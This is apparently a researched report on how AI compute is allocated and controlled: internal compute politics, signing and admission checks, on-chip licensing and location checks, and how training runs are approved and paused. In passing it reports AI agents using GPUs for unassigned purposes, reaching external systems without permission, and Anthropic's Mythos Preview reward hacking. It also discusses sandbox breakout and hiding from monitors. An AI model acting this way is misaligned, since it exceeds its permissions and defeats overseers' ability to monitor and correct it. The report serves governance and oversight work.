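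In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then at Google, photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would not get the compute for it inside Google, and he left to found a company, Elorian. He says that researchers who want more compute now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because that is easier to justify to the leadership. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of the start-up Goodfire, describes the same incentive. He says that those who join the big training run get compute and promotion, while those who don't may get no accelerators at all.

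Two other founders had different experiences. Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of compute at DeepMind when he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. Gemini was later Google's top priority, but he left in 2024 because he thought too little of its compute went to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute to stay, so executives could evidently find spare capacity for someone they wanted to keep. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, where she says she has about as much compute as Google had offered.

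All four spoke under their own names, which makes their accounts stronger than most of what is known about OpenAI. But three of them founded companies, and founders have an interest in telling investors and recruits that researchers with good ideas can't get compute at Google. The accounts also leave out researchers whose requests Google granted. Still, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI after Google cut his team's allocation, which suggests that the problem affected even top researchers.

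Executives can also bypass their own process. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a story Hindustan Times carried in October 2026, that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes reshuffles compute towards projects he thinks are important. The story, also citing unnamed sources, says Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he became its chairman in August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If these claims are right, even the head of the laboratory did not have the final say over compute, and a researcher with a formal allocation had to allow for the chance that a founder would take it away.

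### Google Brain's market in computing credits

Google once gave its researchers much more say over which projects got compute. Before 2023 it had two AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, managed research from the top, while researchers at Google Brain followed their own interests with little supervision. Dai and Goldie told Bloomberg that each Brain researcher received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits for larger projects, and some used the credits of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday.

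As with Ai2's budgets, a researcher who claimed urgency had to spend credits to do so. No executive had to compare her idea with everyone else's, and an unfashionable project could go ahead if she was willing to spend her credits on it.

The method suits small experiments much better than large runs. If 100 researchers had equal credits on the example cluster, each could buy time on about ten GPUs. A project that needed all 1,024 for 90 days would have to persuade all the other researchers to give up their own work for three months. Buying a large part of the machine for one run would also raise the price for everybody else. Managers who want one very large model will therefore either give most of the credits to one project, which amounts to executive allocation, or drop the market.

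Google merged the two laboratories in 2023 to catch up after the launch of ChatGPT. It still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says the pool shrinks when the company trains a large model. He says one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. A pause that long would last the whole example run. No second named source confirms Dai's account, but it would explain why he and Goldie value compute that their own companies have paid for and no manager can reassign.

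### Whether a promised share binds anyone

Researchers at Google lost compute that their managers had promised internally. OpenAI made its best-known compute promise publicly in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

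That wording is narrower than many readers took it to be. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, a column published the same month, Shapira summarised it as 20% of the company's compute resources. The difference grows as the company adds compute. If a developer with 1,024 GPUs promises a team 20% of what it has today, the team can expect 205 GPUs. If the developer later owns 10,240, those 205 are 2% of the total, and the developer can still say it kept its promise. OpenAI also gave no timetable, so it could in principle have delivered little at first and most of the compute near the end of the four years.

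The team seems to have received far less than OpenAI promised, however the promise is interpreted. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never got the promised compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. Fortune's sources said managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Fortune's questions, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz, which relayed the report.

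A person from the team, quoted by OODA Loop, said that management often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that his team had at times struggled for compute. He is the only named source on that point, and he gave no figures. The most specific figure came two years later, when Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

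These reports may share some sources, so they shouldn't count as four separate confirmations. The low number could also partly reflect growth, if someone measured it against a much larger fleet than OpenAI had in July 2023. But for growth alone to turn 20% into 2%, OpenAI would have had to multiply its compute at least tenfold in the team's existence of only about ten months, and growth would not explain refused requests. OpenAI disbanded the team after Sutskever and Leike resigned, so it could no longer argue that it would deliver the compute later.

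OpenAI's pledge was not binding because the executives who made it kept control of the quota. The team could ask for GPUs, but none were reserved for it, and nobody outside the management could order OpenAI to provide them. A binding pledge would need a fixed total from which to calculate the percentage, a due date for each instalment, and usage records that someone other than those who owe the compute can read. Reserving the GPUs in the scheduler is easy, but an administrator can lower the quota in a minute if the management tells her to. Proposals to cap the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable would need the same fixed total.

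Public figures on safety work in 2026 mostly don't show how much compute safety researchers receive for their own experiments. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a company figure that happens to match the old pledge, but it covers only the compute OpenAI uses for monitoring. A 20% overhead is one-sixth of total compute once monitoring is included. If it applied to the example run, monitoring would add about 442,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

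Compute for monitoring may still last longer than a share of compute set aside for safety research. As long as OpenAI refuses to run a model without monitoring, anyone who wants to run the model must also find the compute to monitor it. A safety research team can't block other teams' projects this way, so it must compete with them in the ranking.

### Applying for publicly owned machines

Public programmes have to justify their choice of users to outsiders, so they publish who may apply and how they choose. The rules change from one call for applications to the next, and those described here date from 2024 and 2025.

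The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Government agencies and companies contribute supercomputer time, cloud credits and access to models, and the size of an award depends on which of these the applicant requests. Researchers and teachers based in the United States can apply through a university, a non-profit or a public agency. Small companies can apply if they already hold a federal grant, but commercial developers without one are ineligible. Applicants write a short proposal, and the first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. The main branch supports open research, while a separate one handles sensitive data such as medical records.

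The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The example run would use almost a fifth of them for three months. UK-based researchers apply through calls, each with its own size limits and conditions. The government has also moved towards choosing projects itself. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended appointing programme directors, each with a mission and considerable freedom to decide which projects get compute. Decisions would then be faster but depend on the judgement of a few people, more like OpenAI's system.

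EuroHPC, the body through which the European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers, publishes its limits in GPU-hours. In 2025 it opened three routes for industry, aimed at start-ups and smaller companies in the EU and associated countries. Playground access gives up to 5,000 GPU-hours and Fast Lane up to 50,000. Staff mainly check these requests for eligibility and technical fit. Anyone who needs more must apply for Large Scale access, and experts judge the project's quality, its expected impact and whether the team can carry it out. Academic researchers have a separate call. The programme is for civil applications, and users report on their results when the allocation ends.

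A Playground award would run the example's 1,024 GPUs for less than five hours, and a full Fast Lane award for just under 49, so the developer would have to apply for Large Scale access. That route isn't meant for large American laboratories. A European start-up could apply, but it would need about 2.2 million GPU-hours, 44 times the Fast Lane limit, and a machine large enough for the job. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has 4,480 H100s, but EuroHPC controls only part of its time, and the countries that helped pay for it get the rest. To approve the run there, EuroHPC would have to give one company nearly a quarter of the machine's GPUs for three months.

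## Controlling which software runs

An allocation gives a project GPU-hours, but it doesn't stop the project's members, or someone who has stolen their passwords, from using those hours to run other software. An operator who wants to prevent this has to check the software at several points between the source code and the running job. Most of these checks rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for one file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If the file changes at all, verification fails. Whoever holds the private key therefore decides which software is approved.

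### From source code to running job

Google has published a detailed account of the chain of checks it applies to its own software. Borg assigns and starts jobs in Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg decides whether Borg may start a given job. Google (2019) presented the system, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) describe it as the way Google still verifies where its code came from. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, the system is meant to prevent any employee acting alone, or any attacker with one employee's login, from reaching user data.

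The chain begins with code review. Before most changes can enter the main code store, at least one engineer other than the author must approve them, and so must the owners of the affected system. The owners' control is a right of approval, not a cryptographic key. Approval without reading is harder to detect than a missing approval because it leaves the same record as a careful review. Google also admits that it often can't review every change outside developers make to the open-source code it imports, which matters for training because most frameworks build on such code.

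A build turns source code into a program. If a build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it from the same source gets an identical file, so a second build exposes tampering with the first. Google relies on what it calls verifiable builds. An isolated build system holds the signing key and issues a certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the resulting file. If someone swaps the file later, the hash no longer matches. But an attacker who controlled the build system could give a malicious file a valid certificate, and only an independent rebuild would reveal it.

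The build system packs the program and the libraries it needs into a container image. Many organisations sign the image with a key held by the build system or the security team. The cluster can then reject any image that lacks a valid signature. This check doesn't stop an old image with a known security flaw, because its signature stays valid until someone withdraws the approval.

Admission control is an automatic check that refuses a job unless it meets set conditions. Each Google service has a policy on which code and settings may run under its identity, and changes to the policy need review like any other code change. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing the certificate that identifies the job to other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person or program submitting it has permission to start jobs.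 If someone logged in to a machine and started a program directly, the program would have no certificate with which to request protected data. It could still use the accelerators, so an operator who wants to protect compute has to block direct logins too. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization documentation* describes a similar service for customers who run Kubernetes.

Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but they have to give a reason, and the system logs a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team. At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies. If it finds a violation, it notifies the job's owners but leaves the job running. On the example cluster, each additional day the job ran would use 24,576 GPU-hours and cost about $67,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

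All this assumes that the server runs the operating system the operator installed. Secure boot checks this. When the server starts, its firmware verifies the signature on the first program it loads, that program verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. Whoever administers the firmware decides which keys it accepts. If verification fails, the server doesn't boot and the scheduler loses a machine. If someone with access to the firmware settings turns secure boot off, the server still appears to work normally. The GPU has its own checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how the H100 verifies its firmware against keys fused into the chip at manufacture, so Nvidia, not the chip's owner, controls which firmware it accepts.

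Another party can detect such changes through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, a program on each server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia says its verification service compares these measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Nvidia controls both the root of the certificates and the list of expected values. The program can't change anything on the server, so a GPU that fails keeps running until the operator removes it. The tool attests Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the H100's generation, so the example developer would need another tool.

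Limits on network connections still apply after the job has started. An administrator can allow each server to connect only to the data store and the other 127 servers. The administrator's login to the firewall controls these limits. A blocked connection produces an error in the job and an entry in the firewall's log. If the administrator has allowed connections to the whole internet so that engineers can download software, a job that sends data out breaks no rule and triggers no alert.

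### An approved framework with an unapproved configuration

Suppose the developer has approved a run that trains a coding model on licensed code. An engineer submits a job that uses the approved training framework without changes, but her configuration file points to a folder of customers' messages.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Login and role | Her identity with the list of users | Pass |
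| Quota | 1,024 GPUs requested with a ceiling of 1,024 | Pass |
| Build certificate and image signature | The framework with the approved version | Pass |
| Secure boot and attestation | Host software and GPU firmware with known versions | Pass |
| Network limits | The data store's address with the permitted list | Pass, if both folders are in the same store |
| Configuration | Her settings with the reviewed settings | Fail, if the policy covers settings |

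An engineer can use the same signed image of a training framework to train a coding assistant or a model of customers' private lives, depending on the data and settings. A policy that covers only the image would let either job start. Google's default policy would stop the second, because configurations go through the same review as code and nobody can change a setting at launch without approval.

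Someone could still change the contents of a data folder after the configuration that names it has been reviewed, so the developer would also have to approve a hash of the data. The settings and the hash don't show what the company will do with the finished model, so someone has to approve the purpose of the run separately.

Reviewing every configuration would also slow research, since an engineer may adjust a model's settings many times a day. Google Cloud acknowledges that the iterative development of machine-learning code doesn't suit human review before deployment. It says Google uses "alternative controls" in such cases but doesn't describe them. Development jobs that can't reach sensitive data also run with fewer checks. Google's published chain is therefore strongest for services that handle user data and weaker for much of the work on a training cluster. A reasonable compromise is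 to let engineers change routine settings within fixed ranges but require a second person to approve the data, the starting model, the total GPU-hours and where the results go.

### When AI agents submit the jobs

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, which can include the command that submits a job. Developers already automate job submission, but a typical developer's nightly test pipeline runs much the same job each time, while an agent writes new code and chooses its own settings.

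Human reviewers can't easily keep up with AI agents that prepare experiments. If an agent prepares 50 experiments a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each, the reviews take more than eight hours. The developer can limit the agent's output, hire more reviewers or have another model review the experiments. The rule that a second engineer must approve each change loses much of its value if the reviewer is a model, especially if the agent and the reviewer are copies of the same model and miss the same mistakes.

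Agents also expose a gap in admission control, which examines a container only when it starts. An agent working inside an approved container can write and run new code that nobody has signed. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the developers of an agent called ROME, reports that during training the agent used GPUs for a purpose nobody had assigned, and that the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall. Image signatures do little to prevent such use, so control depends more on limiting what a running job can reach.

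Like the test pipeline, an agent needs its own service account. That account shouldn't be able to sign images, edit policies or use the emergency override, since a model can produce a plausible justification in seconds. A low quota helps most. An agent limited to eight GPUs for one day can waste at most 192 GPU-hours, or about $530, before a person has to approve more. The quota has to apply to the total across all the agent's jobs, or the agent could exceed it by running many small ones.

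Google's system already limits what any one account can do alone, whether the risk comes from malice, a stolen password or a mistake, so the operator doesn't have to judge an agent's intentions first.

### What the chip itself could enforce

The operator can remove nearly all of these controls because its own administrators hold most of the keys. Proposals for enforcement inside the chip would give a key to the chipmaker, a regulator or several governments, so that the controls bind the operator too.

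Under a usage licence, a chip works normally only while it has a valid signed permission. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates, and a newly signed licence tops it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit causes faults that make the chip useless. Each circuit needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A milder scheme, from the research institute RAND, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If that happened on the first day of the example run, the run would take about 25 years.

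Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. An answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which for a server in Singapore rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion can also cause delays. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS suggests using it for routine checks and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

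Networking limits would let chips exchange data quickly only within an approved group. One proposal that Ansari discusses would restrict traffic beyond the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, a single link would take at least 140 seconds to transfer a 70-billion-parameter model, far too long for a run that exchanges results at every step. But newer training methods exchange data far less often. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, which were in several places, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second transfer would lengthen training by about 6%, which a determined developer would accept.

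### How ready these mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring what hardware does, six for verifying claims about it and seven for enforcing rules. It gives each a rating on a four-point scale, and some get different ratings for different versions. The main entries are:

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud usage records, power monitoring | Physical inspection | Cloud access control, export controls |
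| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registry | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Counting FLOP on the chip | Proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches, hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | None | Several parties' signatures before a run can start | Networking limits inside the chip |

The scale is adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. "Currently deployable" requires a production system or a functional prototype, "near-term" means only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. Ansari based the ratings on published work from 2022 to 2026 and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He did not test any hardware,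 so the ratings indicate a mechanism's maturity much better than how well it would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are largely in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If development began in April 2026, enough chips would have metering between late 2031 and 2034.

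Location checks have moved faster. In December 2025, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool that couldn't alter a GPU's operation. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI may have used to train GPT-4.5. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

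The Chip Security Act, which is close to becoming law, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached banned users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

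In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He concedes that Nvidia never put this in writing, but its November announcement makes his account more credible. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Usage licences and networking limits inside AI chips are still only proposals.

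### Objections to control inside the chip

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues against built-in controls on the grounds that a way to disable GPUs would give attackers a single target. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The argument is strong against off-switches, because anyone who stole the licensing key could threaten every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. It is much weaker against location checks, which report where a chip is but can't shut it down. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch.

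Location checks depend on keys stored in the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler who has the chip may be able to extract them. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests. Nvidia designed the H100's existing protections for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the machine's operator, and they don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Ansari argues that protection needn't be perfect as long as cheating costs more than compliance and leaves traces an inspector can find. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor added at the factory is a more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run.

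Cost is a poor argument against location checks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than a sixth of the rent for the example run at October's price. The overhead of licensing circuits is harder to estimate. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use. An alternative design would pass all of a chip's traffic through a separate security processor, but nobody has published how much that would slow training.

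The hardest objection to answer is that whoever holds the key could abuse it. If the United States could disable exported chips, it could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. China's internet regulator has already accused Nvidia of building kill switches and tracking into the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that Nvidia denied it. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. If all of them had to sign, one government could block a run by not answering. If a majority were enough, the outvoted governments would still need the others' permission to use their own machines.

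## Approving, pausing and stopping a training run

A valid signature and unused quota allow the example run to start, but whether it should start and whether it should continue are separate decisions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training that their own systems had allowed.

### From proposal to restart

A team that wants a training run first writes a proposal describing what it wants to train, the starting model and the data, and estimating the compute needed. In the example, the estimate is 2.2 million GPU-hours and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Managers need it to judge the cost and to notice later if the run has grown beyond what they approved. Developers keep these proposals private, along with the size at which a run needs senior approval.

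More is known about the conditions for launching a run, at least at OpenAI. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also from OpenAI, adds that frontier training should have no live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, but both happen too late to determine whether a run starts.

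It is less clear who approves a training run. Under OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under plans published by 2025, Google DeepMind would send its response to internal safety councils once a model reached an alert threshold, and Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. These procedures depend on what a model can do, so a very large run can start before any of these bodies has met.

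In August, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors a model during a training run. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the model could keep acting for an hour. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the teams are responsible for it.

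The main published reason for stopping a training run is that safeguards have fallen behind the model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found such conditions in the company policies it compared. The policies also provide for tests during training. A developer that finds a problem can sometimes return to an earlier copy of the model instead of stopping. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from a copy saved before the model learned to do this. On the example cluster, three lost days would amount to 73,728 GPU-hours, which would cost about $202,000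 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

Companies have published some conditions for a restart, but hardly anything about who may order one.

### The pauses of 2026

The 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents that the companies were training or testing reached external systems without permission. OpenAI described its summer pause in the August post and in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The terms below for OpenAI's September pause come from its statement as the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported it.

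| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company; no person named | The company; no person named | The company; no person named |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned RL run | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models |
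| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations under stricter controls | Work on less capable models | Lower-risk RL environments |
| How long | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Began by 25 September; end date unclear | Several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| Condition for restart | New safety and security requirements for the training environment | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | A new classifier; manual review for some environments |

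The disruption at OpenAI lasted longer than two weeks. Immediately after the first incident, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, giving safety research priority for the new, more secure environments. Many workloads were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. The August post mentions a pause only in reinforcement learning, so pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, may have continued. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued.

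Anthropic can pause some training environments, the sets of tasks and tools with which it trains a model, while the model continues training in others. This helps explain two statements that seem to conflict. On 14 August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks.

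Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and required every repaired one to pass a new review before being used in another training run. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because the research team whose work a pause would interrupt can also dismiss an alert.

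The September pause was broader than the summer one, and less is known about how it ended. A developer can also cancel a release without stopping the training behind it. That September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company called this a separate case and hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

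In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards a new model must meet before training. A developer with no other work for the example cluster would waste about $2.8 million in rent over six weeks.

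In all these cases the company that wanted to train also decided when it was safe to resume. Outsiders had no independent measurements of what the machines were doing in the meantime.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's training teams would have to write a safety case arguing that the run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, built to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

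For the example run, the main claim might be that the model won't cause serious harm outside the cluster while it trains. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the team would support this claim by showing that the training tasks don't reward cheating, that the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model acts) holds even when earlier versions of the model try to break out, and that the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If each layer failed once in ten attempts and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand. That independence is doubtful, because a model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be good at hiding from a monitor.

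*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's approval procedure. A second member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the people training the model have to respond. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, which is stricter than the August rule. OpenAI must have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on the case if someone finds a new flaw that undermines it. Auditors and the board's safety committee get access to the documents.

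This would give a training run named approvers, which the older framework did not clearly do. One strength of the veto is that a research chief who wants the run can't outvote the head of safety. But every reviewer works for OpenAI, and the chief scientist also helps decide which projects get compute. The veto's strength also depends on how well the head of safety is protected from being overruled or replaced by the chief executive.

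OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice internally, and in November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It admits that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they also apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment. A pretraining run the size of the example could therefore start without a safety case.

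### What binds the decision-maker

A company can usually change its own rules. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This commitment was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic also said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Many readers nevertheless took it as a promise to stop even if nobody else did.

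Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in February 2026, weakened the company's commitment to pause training. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and alignment goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that these goals are not hard commitments but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

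The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. Against this, a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the change lets a company continue if it is behind or level with its rivals. Which side is right depends largely on whether one company's pause makes others slow down, and the events of 2026 do little to settle that. Anthropic delayed a major run though it had made no hard commitment to do so, but only by some weeks. OpenAI has said that its own pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

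OpenAI still says it will slow or stop developing systems it can't sufficiently safeguard when continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", and the company itself decides which risks are unacceptable.

Laws in California and the European Union put some pressure on developers, but neither requires them to get permission before training a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework contains a firm promise to pause, the state can enforce it. But a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes its reasons, and a goal that is expressly not a commitment is hard to enforce. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

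Both laws also apply mainly to training runs larger than the example. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP. The example run uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 30% of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, applies its risk procedures to released models and only in some cases to internal use. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so a pause in training may well be voluntary. OpenAI told the White House of its plans before it delayed Astra in August, but a White House official described this too as voluntary.

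Amodei wants a law that goes further, requiring companies to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model and letting regulators block the training if they judge the risks unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with a proposal for shared standards, under which a company would have to prove its safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce these standards. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A FLOP threshold is cruder, but a regulator can apply it before the run starts.

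### Requiring several parties to approve a run

Under multiparty authorisation, no company could start a training run above a set size on its own. Several parties would have to approve it, much as the two-person rule prevents one officer from launching a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues discussed the idea in 2024 as an exploratory proposal for AI chips.

Suppose the developer, the cloud provider, an independent evaluator and two governments each hold a signing key. The developer submits a file that contains the compute estimate, the safety case and a hash of the settings and data. Each party that approves signs the file, and admission control refuses the job unless the file has enough signatures. The approval covers one run and expires on a set date. If the developer changes the data, the old signatures no longer count. The system also has to add up the compute of all jobs that continue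 from the same saved model, or the developer could split the run into jobs that each fall below the limit.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose each party would wrongly approve one in five dangerous runs and approve nine in ten safe runs in time.

| Signatures required | Chance that a dangerous run gets approval | Chance that a safe run gets approval in time |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 20% | 90% |
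| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

On these invented numbers, requiring three of five approvals is better than relying on a single approver on both counts. But the calculation depends on the parties judging independently. If all five rely on the developer's own tests, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of approving a dangerous run could be close to 20% again.

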